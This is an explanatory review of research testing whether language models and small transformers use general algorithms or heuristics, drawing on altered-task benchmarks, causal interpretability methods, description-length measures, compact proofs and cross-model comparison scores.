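Models have little trouble with altered facts when they only have to look them up, but more when they have to use them over several steps. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed details in a football database, such as players' nationalities and clubs' countries. They asked models the same kinds of question about the real and altered tables, without telling them which table they had.

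| Question | Fall in GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on altered tables |
|---|---|
| Read one entry | 0 points |
| Connect several tables | 10 points |
| Connect tables and compare or order events | 19 points |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score on the hardest questions fell only from 95% to 89%, a difference of four questions out of 74. In many of the answers that changed, the models' explanations relied on real-world facts instead of the table. So the models could read the altered entries but sometimes used familiar facts instead.

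Results on other tests are less encouraging. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems contradicted a rule it knew. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six leading models on open-ended "what if" questions, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable laws often determine the consequences.

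Most of the models in these tests are small or have since been surpassed by newer ones, so the results are a better guide to which alterations cause errors than to how often they cause them in today's best models.

### Predicting errors from inside the model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, combined altered inputs with internal evidence. They asked whether a mechanism identified on familiar prompts could predict which answers would be right on unfamiliar ones. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, in a version trained to follow instructions, on five tasks:

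- Given two names, one of which appears again later, give the name that isn't repeated.
- Decide whether a price lies between two limits.
- Name the country a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- Obey an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter.

The researchers altered each task in two ways, for example by using Chinese names, adding typing errors or including a misleading extra option. They didn't know exactly what the model's training data contained, so they chose alterations that made the model less accurate without, in their view, changing how the task should be solved. In the task involving names, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with a reworded prompt.

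Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the usual mechanism produced an answer. Earlier research suggests that in the names task, the model stores whether the name it needs came first or second. Suppose a prompt mentions Ann and Bob, then says that Bob gave a book to someone, and the model answers "Ann". If the mechanism is working, the activations should contain the value "first". The researchers copy that value into runs on other prompts that the model answers correctly. In a prompt about Carl and Dora, the model should now choose Carl, whichever name was right before. If the model makes the expected choice in most of these runs, the method predicts that "Ann" was correct. The researchers don't need to know the right answer to the Ann and Bob prompt, because they can get the expected value from the model's own answer.

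*Value probing* takes less compute. The researchers train a linear probe to distinguish "first" from "second" in the part of the activations that stores the position. They predict that the model's answer to a new prompt is right if the probe classifies its activations with high confidence, and wrong if the activations lie near the boundary between the two values.

They compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer, and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows one alteration per task, with the score on familiar prompts followed by the score on altered ones. The confidence scores use the first tokens of the answer, and the probe reads the last token of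 the prompt.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe for right answers | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Cities: different examples | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Exam: misleading option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
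| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations. Value probing did worse, and was often no better than the model's confidence.

Probes that predict whether an answer is right also scored higher when they read the activations that carried the proposed variable. Averaged over the tasks, these probes scored 0.90 on familiar prompts and 0.78 on altered ones, while probes that read activations treated as background scored 0.73 and 0.68. On familiar prompts, many parts of the network contain signs that an answer is right, but most of these signs become unreliable when the prompt changes. Those that remain reliable tend to be in the parts that affect the answer.

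This result lets researchers identify a mechanism on one set of inputs and use it to predict which answers will be wrong on another. Geiger and colleagues wanted explanations to support this kind of prediction about new inputs. A successful swap wasn't enough by itself, because some values in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

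Like other methods based on swaps, counterfactual simulation tests whether a proposed mechanism is at work, not whether that mechanism is a general algorithm. It did well on cities and countries, where the correct method is essentially a lookup table. It also needs a proposed mechanism, and for the exam questions the researchers could only propose that the model stores the position of its chosen option. That leaves out all the physics and law needed to choose the option. On familiar exam questions, the method did slightly worse than confidence.

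### When a general method fails

Suppose a network has a correct procedure for comparing prices but reads an unfamiliar currency symbol as a digit. It will compare the wrong numbers and give wrong answers, even though the comparison itself works. These errors count against the network as a whole only if reading such symbols is part of the task.

Linguists similarly distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker manages on a particular occasion with limited memory and attention. Wu and colleagues suggest that people have the competence to add in an unfamiliar base, even if they need extra time to do it reliably. A model might also have a general method that it can't always carry out.

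One reply is to check separately that the model understands the altered conditions. GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so a simple misunderstanding of the base doesn't explain why it got most of the sums wrong. Another is to give the model more time or more attempts, because a low first score can greatly understate what it can do. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted how altered software would behave. On a small set of 37 delayed effects, it got 54% right with its reasoning mode off and 78% with it on. One of the smallest models that Liu and colleagues tested solved 8% of three-digit base 7 additions on the first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts. Random guessing would rarely do as well, since two such numbers have almost 600 possible sums.

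But if we can attribute every failure to performance, no failure will ever count against a general method. The pattern of errors helps to limit this. On McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs, people recruited online were right 75% of the time when the first sentence implied the second and 77% when it didn't. Their mistakes looked like lapses, whereas the models' mistakes were almost all on pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer. Even this pattern isn't decisive, because people also make agreement errors when another noun comes between subject and verb, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the rule.

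A researcher with access to the activations can test more directly whether the model gave a wrong answer because it misread the input. If the model misjudges a price with an unfamiliar symbol, the researcher can replace its internal value for that price with the one from the same price with a familiar symbol. If the answer becomes right, the model probably failed at reading the price, not at comparing it.

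### When a heuristic passes

McCoy and colleagues also retrained their models with 30,000 extra examples like those in their test, and BERT then did very well on it. To check whether BERT had stopped using the heuristics, they retrained it again, leaving out some kinds of sentence. It handled some of the missing kinds correctly, including sentences that began with words like "certainly" or "probably". But when they left out passive sentences that did imply the second sentence, it got none of them right. The extra training examples still included many passives that didn't, so BERT had probably replaced one heuristic with another, that a passive first sentence never implies the second. The original test couldn't have revealed this.

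Even reliably correct answers can also leave the method unclear. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes models' written solutions to 66 + 50 in base 7. Some carry at seven and get 146. Others convert the numbers to 48 and 35, add them in base 10 to get 83, and convert back to 146. Both methods are correct, but the second depends on base-10 addition, which the model could do with a bag of heuristics. We would then learn little from its success in base 7 about how it adds in base 10.

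Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure. If a heuristic fails on one input in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random tests will miss it. The sorting networks that failed on consecutive numbers had passed ordinary tests because those tests rarely included such inputs. It is better to leave whole kinds of input out of training and then test on them, as McCoy and colleagues did, or to examine the network for a suspected rule and design inputs to break it. But both methods require someone to think of the weakness first.

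### When is it still the same task?

Someone who carries whenever a column reaches ten has a general algorithm for addition in base 10. If they do the same in base 9, they will get many sums wrong, but their algorithm still works for every sum in base 10. Wu and colleagues treat addition in base 9 and base 10 as versions of one task because the same procedure works for both if you change the number at which you carry. That is reasonable, but GPT-4's failures in base 9 are evidence of a heuristic for addition only if the task includes other bases.

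A similar dispute arose over letter puzzles, such as "if a b c becomes a b d, what does i j k become?" *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 with a scrambled alphabet and argued that a model capable of general analogical reasoning should do about equally well with any alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) with evidence that language models can handle the scrambled versions too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added comprehension checks and found that the GPT models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for failure, but a puzzle may still be harder when every step requires consulting an unfamiliar alphabet.

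To choose alterations, researchers therefore have to decide two parts of the missing standard, which inputs belong to the task and which answers are right. For open-ended language, this may be easier than writing down a complete algorithm. Nobody can specify every step of giving good legal advice, but most people would agree that changing the client's name shouldn't change the advice. Researchers can test a model against many such judgements without knowing the intermediate steps of a correct procedure or how long it should be. In less clear cases, people disagree about the right answer. "The committee are" is normal in British English but sounds wrong to many Americans, so a model's choice of verb there doesn't show whether it matches verbs to their subjects.

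### When the altered cases are in the training data

A model may do well on an altered task because it saw that task in training. GPT-4's better results in bases 8 and 16 suggest that familiarity matters. Wu and colleagues couldn't know how often any of their alterations appeared in the training data, so the gap in performance between original and altered tasks might be larger for new conditions. A published test also becomes less useful once later models train on it.

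Researchers can generate new examples, and long sums make it practically impossible to memorize every answer. But a model that has seen enough base 7 arithmetic could learn a separate method for base 7 and apply it to new numbers. Altered cases in the training data therefore make a good score weaker evidence of a general rule, but they don't show that the model lacks one. Children learn grammar from examples too, and a model may need sentences like "The key to the cabinets is" to learn that the verb agrees with the subject.

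A more reliable remedy is to control the training data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) identifies sentences that could teach a model that agreement depends on sentence structure, so that researchers can remove them before training. The criteria cover every sentence with another noun phrase between subject and verb, even if both nouns are singular, because some languages also mark features such as gender that could reveal the rule. The training data can still include a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" elsewhere, for example after "she lost", but the model must generalize to sentences where the phrase is the subject. This is practical for models that researchers train themselves, but nobody outside the companies can do it for commercial models.

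## Can the length of a description tell them apart?

A model that had learned separate methods for bases 7, 8 and 9 could pass every test with new numbers in those bases. But it would take longer to describe than a model with a single method that works in any base. Researchers have therefore tried to use a short description as a sign that a model has learned a general algorithm. The idea is attractive for language because it doesn't seem to require a known correct algorithm to compare the model with.

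### Counting the bits

The *two-part description length* of a set of answers is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to list its exceptions. The best description has the smallest total. Making the rule one bit longer therefore improves the description if it saves more than one bit of exceptions, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*.

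The table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the complete table takes about 87,000 bits. The Python expression (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division, gives every entry correctly and is nine characters long, or 72 bits at eight bits per character.

Most other rules have some. To list an exception, you need 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give its answer.

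| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| (a+b)%113 | 72 | 0 |
| A rule that is right on 99% of pairs | depends on the rule | 2,600 |
| A rule that is right on 90% of pairs | depends on the rule | 26,000 |
| a+b, without wrapping around | 24 | 129,000 |
| Complete table | 0 | 87,000 |

The rule a+b is a third as long as the correct one, so a heuristic can look simpler than the algorithm if its description leaves out its errors. This rule is wrong on 6,328 pairs, and listing them takes more space than the complete table. But every wrong answer is exactly 113 too high, and the six extra characters in the correct rule describe that pattern and replace 129,000 bits of exceptions.

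These totals form a scale with no natural cut-off. A rule that is right on 99.9% of pairs needs fewer than 300 bits of exceptions, which is much closer to the length of the exact formula than to that of the table. If the right answers are known, we can require that there be no exceptions, but an exact description could still take 72 bits, 5,000 or 87,000. We can't tell from the count at what length a set of exact rules stops being an algorithm and becomes a lookup table.

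Whether a rule is shorter than a table also depends on how many cases the task includes. If the task had only ten pairs, a table of their answers would take 68 bits, slightly less than the formula.

### Shorter proofs that a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured a different length, the amount of calculation needed to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

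The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. On this simple account, a 40 gets more attention than three 39s combined but less than four, so the method suits lists of four numbers better than longer ones. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

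Like the guarantees for networks that combine shuffles, each proof uses a general argument and a calculation on the network's weights to set a minimum for the network's accuracy. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its calculation.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. The cubic proof checks only simpler lists, those with at most one number besides the largest and the last. The researchers proved that if a network of this kind gets all the simpler versions of a list right, it also gets the full list right. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to on the order of 64³. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by assuming the worst case for numbers well below the largest. The head puts so little attention on those numbers that it hardly matters which ones they are.

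| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of values a proof must take from the network because the explanation doesn't provide them. The brute-force proof treats the network as an unknown function that gives 64 scores to each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion values in total. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values unexplained. In general, proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter.

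The shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, because each simplification ignored something the network does. The guarantee weakened more when the simplification fitted the network poorly. For example, some proofs replaced the whole attention calculation with a single pattern in which attention depends only on the size of the number, and these tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to that pattern. A short proof is therefore informative only if its guarantee is also high, just as a short rule is useful only if it has few exceptions.

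The savings in computation were much larger for longer lists. With 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, too many to carry out. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The main obstacle was accounting for how small errors combine. A network calculates attention by multiplying several matrices, and replacing the final product with one simple pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm and still have no short proof of its accuracy, because the proof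 would also have to account for all the network's small deviations from the algorithm.

These proofs still depend on a reference, because they guarantee how often the network gives the right answer, which most open-ended language lacks.

### Describing the network instead of the task

Researchers don't need to know the right answers if they describe what the network does. An exception is then a case where the network's output doesn't match the description, whether or not the output is right.

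The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, proposes such a count in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The count adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once you know it. The paper's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

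With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Saying that the last gate is an OR gate takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total of explanation plus surprise falls to about 107 bits. Another 22 bits describe how the gates in the lower half mirror those in the upper half, so that the two halves always give opposite results. One of them must then be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

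ARC calls such accounts heuristic explanations, but here "heuristic" describes the explanation, not the network. ARC assumes that the unexplained parts have no particular structure until someone finds some, rather than that they combine in the worst way. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But the estimates are not certain, because someone may later find a structure that changes them.

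Using the network's own outputs also means that a heuristic's errors no longer count against it. If a network adds without ever wrapping around, the rule a+b describes its outputs in 24 bits with no exceptions. This heuristic then has a shorter description than the correct algorithm.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same outputs, so the 72-bit formula fits a network that uses a complete lookup table just as well as one that adds by rotation. Similarly, "always TRUE" is a shorter description of the circuit's outputs than the 23-bit explanation, but it doesn't explain how the gates produce them.

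Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore require more than matching outputs. They add the length of an explanation to the information needed to correct it so that it matches the model. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the model does. They then look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a limit that the user has to choose.

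With this requirement, the network with the lookup table needs a long description, though it gets every answer right. A short description is enough for the network that never wraps around, which gets half its answers wrong. Length can therefore show whether a network uses one rule or thousands of separate ones, but not whether the rule is right.

### Measuring the weights directly

Compressing the weights avoids the need to write an explanation. In theory, a network's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces its weights. No general method can calculate this length, but any compressed file of the weights sets an upper limit on it.

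Ordinary compression works badly because most of the information in a network's weights is noise left over from its random start and training. DeMoss and colleagues removed as much of this noise as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount. They rounded the weights, replaced large matrices with simpler approximations, and compressed the result with a standard program. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler approaches.

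They used this method on transformers trained to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. The networks' complexity rose as they memorized their training pairs. It fell in the networks trained with suitable regularization when they grokked. Networks trained without regularization stayed complex and never generalized.

The result depended on how the researchers compressed the weights. With rounding alone, the estimates were about twice as high, and for addition and subtraction the rise and fall were no longer clear in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. With the standard program alone, the estimates hardly changed during training. DeMoss and colleagues also used compressed size to calculate an upper limit on a network's error rate on unseen pairs. Even for networks that had generalized, the limit was too loose to rule out any error rate, so their compressed size was still far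 larger than the length of the formula.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar fall in a 48-layer transformer that did arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size, so that weight decay couldn't lower the estimate simply by shrinking all the weights. They then divided each layer into four-by-four blocks and estimated the length of the shortest program that could produce each block. The total fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This method can detect repeated blocks and simple patterns within a block, but it would miss a regular wave spread over a hundred weights.

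The overall size of the weights is a cruder measure. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), it shrank steadily while networks moved from memorizing to generalizing. But DeMoss and colleagues point out that small weights can still store a lot of fine detail.

All these studies describe changes within networks that researchers already knew had learned modular arithmetic. A fall in complexity is a useful sign that a network has replaced many separate answers with something more compact. A single measurement of a network whose task nobody understood would be much harder to interpret.

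Storage limits allow a more direct argument. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers on random answers, which have no pattern to exploit, and estimated that they could memorize about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training set for division modulo 113 was half of all the problems, and its answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorize them. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than that. If the estimate is right, these networks had no room for a table of their training answers and must have used something shorter.

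But the difference was small, and other networks generalized immediately even though they had plenty of room to memorize. The argument also rules out only a complete table. A language model is far too small to store every sentence it can continue sensibly, but it could hold a very large bag of heuristics.

### Splitting a language model into parts

Parameter decomposition combines compression with a search for separate mechanisms. Researchers split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes the ideal as minimizing the total complexity, in bits, of the components used on each input. Naming one of 1,024 components takes ten bits, and recording how strongly the network uses it takes a few more.

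In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used the components to study how the model closes brackets and chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her". They didn't need to know in advance what algorithm the model used.

They also describe how the search for short descriptions could fail. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example and choose its weights so that it gives the model's output on that example. Each description would then be as short as possible, naming just one component. But the components together would be a giant lookup table that revealed nothing about the model, and the person could build it without looking inside the model.

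To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues required that any combination of the components not needed for an input could be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. An invented component would usually fail this requirement because it interferes with other examples. During training, a second program searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage. The components only partly met the requirement. The damage to the model's predictions, on a standard measure, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching but 40.2 after 320.

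Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of weights isn't the same as a short description of the computation those weights carry out. They know of no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. They suggest a sliding scale, from short descriptions with only the most important components to long ones that reproduce the model completely. A researcher could then describe the same behaviour as a simple rule at the short end of the scale and as that rule with hundreds of exceptions at the long end.

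### Short in which language?

The formula for addition modulo 113 takes nine characters because Python already has symbols for adding and taking remainders. In a language with a single symbol for the complete table, the table would be shorter than the formula. The same problem affects quus, the invented operation that matches addition for small numbers and otherwise gives 5. Quus takes more words to define than addition only because we already have a word for addition. In a language with a symbol for quus but not for addition, quus would be the shorter rule.

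Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount hardly matters for a very large dataset. But the whole table for addition modulo 113 takes only about 11 kilobytes, and a translation program could easily be longer.

Even within one language, the length of a description depends on how the exceptions are encoded. The figure of 26,000 bits for a rule that is right on 90% of pairs came from listing each exception separately. A more efficient code for which pairs are exceptions reduces the total to about 14,700 bits for the same rule with the same errors.

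The choice of variables also affects the length of a description. In the same-or-different task from Geiger and colleagues, the obvious procedure makes three comparisons. If we write each one as a table with four entries, the procedure takes 12 bits. The alternative model calculates the final answer from all four objects at once, which takes 16 bits, plus 4 for its unused variable and 2 for copying the answer to the output, for a total of 22. The alternative is almost twice as long, even though the two models translate perfectly into each other. Similarly, the network that multiplied modulo 113 had no short description in terms of waves until Nguyen renumbered its inputs.

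One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to let the network's design determine the code. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give a solution a longer code the more precisely its weights must be set to keep the network's predictions about the same. In Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, an estimate based on this closely matched how much the researchers could compress the weights before predictions got noticeably worse.

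This measure is less arbitrary, but it shows what is simple for a particular kind of network. A rotation may be simple for a transformer and column addition simple for a person. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the length of an explanation depends partly on who has to understand it. They rely on a conjecture that people can understand most of the patterns a capable model uses.

Some comparisons of length are still meaningful even though length depends on the choice of language. Few people would choose a language in which a 72-bit formula became longer than an 87,000-bit table. But if one description of a network takes 14,000 bits and another takes 20,000, another equally reasonable language could make the first description longer.

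### Irregular verbs and idioms

Some English verbs have correct past tenses that break the rule "add -ed". Suppose English had 5,000 verbs, 200 of them irregular. Spelling out every past tense, at seven letters each, would take about 165,000 bits. Using the rule and listing the irregular verbs would take about 7,000 bits, if each entry identified the verb and gave a five-letter past tense. The rule shortens the description so much that it clearly captures something general.

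But the 7,000 bits of exceptions have to stay, because a network without them would write "goed" and "taked". In a network that adds modulo 113, the same number of bits would mean wrong answers on about 340 pairs of numbers. We can tell the correct exceptions from the errors only because we already know English and arithmetic.

The exceptions also have patterns. "Sing" becomes "sang", "ring" becomes "rang" and "drink" becomes "drank", so a rule that changes "i" to "a" before "ng" or "nk" would shorten the list. The rule fails on "bring", "think", "sting" and "blink", which would need their own entries. If it still shortens the list by more bits than it takes to state, the shortest accurate description of English will include it, even though it is a heuristic by the definition used here. A network with many such rules and a list of corrections might therefore contain the best description available.

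Idioms cause similar problems. The words "kick" and "bucket" don't tell you that "kicked the bucket" can mean "died", so that meaning needs its own entry. But the verb still takes the regular "-ed", so storing the whole phrase separately for each tense would be wasteful. The entry also has to record which grammatical forms keep the idiom's meaning. "The beans were spilled" can still mean that someone revealed a secret, but "the bucket was kicked" usually means only that someone kicked a bucket.

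If the data are ordinary text, even a perfect description leaves a lot unexplained. If "beach" follows "On Sunday we went to the" 8% of the time, recording that the writer chose "beach" takes 3.6 bits however well we understand English, so those bits aren't evidence of a missing rule. Describing the model's own probabilities instead would avoid this problem, but the description would then include the model's mistakes as well as the real irregularities of English.

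If someone finds a shorter, equally accurate description of a language model's internal workings, the original was longer than necessary. But if nobody does, the length alone doesn't show whether English needs so many rules, the model didn't learn some patterns, or people haven't yet recognized the patterns it uses.

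## What do these tests show when applied to language?

Turning an English request into a database query is a language task with answers that researchers can check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used this task to compare two small models with the same design but different training. Each request came with a table description that used synonyms of the words in the request. For "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the description lists a table called "backup" with a "website" column, so the right query is "SELECT website FROM backup". A general method has to look these names up in the description.

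Habibi and colleagues trained one model on requests with descriptions and another on the same requests without them. On new requests without descriptions, the second model still got 93.5% of the table and column names right, presumably because it had learned which names tend to go with which words. The first model got 99.1% right when it had descriptions.

To find out whether the models used the descriptions, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were identical except for one name in the description, which was correct in one prompt and wrong in the other. A model passed on a pair if it met three rules:

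- **Sensitivity:** changing the name shifts the model's preference between the two possible answers by at least 0.4 logits.
- **Localization:** copying the activations at that name from the correct prompt, in a single layer, undoes at least 90% of the shift.
- **Reuse:** the layer that works for the most pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with descriptions passed on 76% of pairs. The other model never saw a description in training and still passed on 59%, so a pass isn't good evidence that a model has learned to use descriptions. The sensitivity rule accepts a shift in either direction, so a model can meet it even if the correct name makes the right answer less likely. The localization rule is easy to meet in the earliest layers because the prompts differ only in one name, and copying that name's activations early enough is almost the same as putting the correct name back.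 In the model trained with descriptions, layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passes.

The rules distinguished the models better when the wrong name was a synonym of the correct one, such as "cost" for "price". The models then differed by 30 to 35 percentage points, compared with 5 to 10 for unrelated words. An out-of-place word may disturb any model, but a synonym mainly affects one that reads the description closely.

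But a simpler test also separated the models. The table shows how often each model got the whole query exactly right.

| | No description in the prompt | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 72.1% | 10.4% |
| Trained with descriptions | 0.0% | 94.0% |

Habibi and colleagues argue that their rules separate the models better than accuracy does, because the models' pass rates differ by 17 points and their accuracy on names by only about 5. But their accuracy on whole queries differs by 22 points. Adding or removing the description makes the contrast even clearer, and doesn't require looking inside the models.

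The researchers limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm. They exclude open-ended writing, where several quite different algorithms may be equally valid. Even for queries, they could write the rules only because they knew which word in the prompt a correct method had to use.

### Comparing models without naming their method

If nobody can name the algorithm, a researcher can still ask whether two models use the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this, which they call *congruity*. To compare models A and B, a researcher takes these steps:

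1. Find parts of each model that don't matter for the task, and alter or remove some of them to make two variants of each model. The variants should still use the original model's method.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure the distance between variants by how poorly a linear formula predicts the activations of one from those of the other, in both directions.
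4. Check whether a variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to a variant of B. Make the same check starting from B.
5. Repeat with new variants and count how often a variant is closer to its own sibling.

If this happens every time, the models are easy to tell apart and their congruity is 0. If it happens half the time, the activations can't be used to tell which model a variant came from, and congruity is 1. If it happens three quarters of the time, congruity is 0.5. Because the score pools the checks for both models, it could also be 1 if A's variants were always closest to each other and B's never were.

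Sun and Toneva first tried the score on networks whose methods they knew. They built transformers by hand that used six different methods to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. Four of the methods sorted the list and compared it with the numbers in order. The other two looked for duplicates by counting, since a list of ten such numbers with no duplicates must contain all of them. The researchers then made 100 variants of each network, all at least 96% accurate.

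Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflected how similar the methods were even though the networks gave nearly the same answers. This is good evidence that congruity measures something about method, but it depended on having known algorithms. All six methods were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how a network that uses a heuristic would score.

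Sun and Toneva next compared language models on the task from Schiffman's study, which is to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. The similarity scores mostly agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva weren't sure why. The families also differ in design and training data, which may partly explain the low similarity between them.

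Finally, they looked for a simpler task that resembled part of ordinary next-word prediction. They gave GPT-2 a list such as "tree: noun; run: verb; fluffy:", which it should continue with "adjective", and compared its activations on this task with its activations while predicting ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation.

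Congruity with part-of-speech identification is a clue about a task for which nobody can write down an algorithm, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 analyses the grammar of the sentence. Sun and Toneva point out that a very small transformer can close brackets using a simple rule that checks for an earlier opening bracket.

Whether two models use the same method also depends on how detailed the description of the method is, as with the clock and the pizza. Sun and Toneva quantify this with *interpretive compression*, the greatest distance between any two networks that fit the same description. A description that specifies every weight fits only one network, so its compression is zero. The description "gives the right answer" fits every network that does the task, including one that uses a lookup table, so its compression is as large as possible.

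They proved a limit on how different two methods can be. They measure this difference by how far a network that fits one description can be from the nearest network that fits the other:

difference between methods ≤ compression of both descriptions + distance between activations + error terms

If both descriptions are detailed, similar activations guarantee similar methods. If the descriptions are loose, the limit is too high to guarantee anything.

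Congruity also doesn't show whether a shared method is good. Two models that both chose the less frequent name in a sentence could have high congruity even if that rule was wrong for the task. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that knowing two models are equivalent doesn't tell us what they do. The score could still save work, because a researcher who understood a small model's method could apply that understanding to a larger model that used it too.

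### One mechanism for several constructions

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism within a single model. "I know that the man liked" needs an object, such as "him", but "I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is the object. Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the empty place after "liked" the *gap*. The same relation appears in "It was the boy that the man liked". A model might have a separate rule for each construction or one mechanism for all of them. A single mechanism would be more economical and closer to what many linguists expect.

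In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether seven constructions share structure, mainly in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the activations for one construction. Swapping activations along this direction made the model predict a full stop instead of "him", as though the sentence had a filler. They then made the same swap in the other constructions.

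The swaps transferred much better between filler–gap constructions than to subject–verb agreement. They also transferred poorly to sentences that had the same possible endings but no filler, so the direction didn't simply make a full stop more likely. Transfer tended to go from common constructions to rarer ones.

The transfer was far from complete. It was weaker when one sentence had "who" and the other "what", even within the same construction, although standard grammar treats the two alike. Directions from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to parts of two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for how consistent behaviour must be to count as following a rule. The model may follow the grammatical rule imperfectly, or the rule may be less tidy in people than linguists assume.

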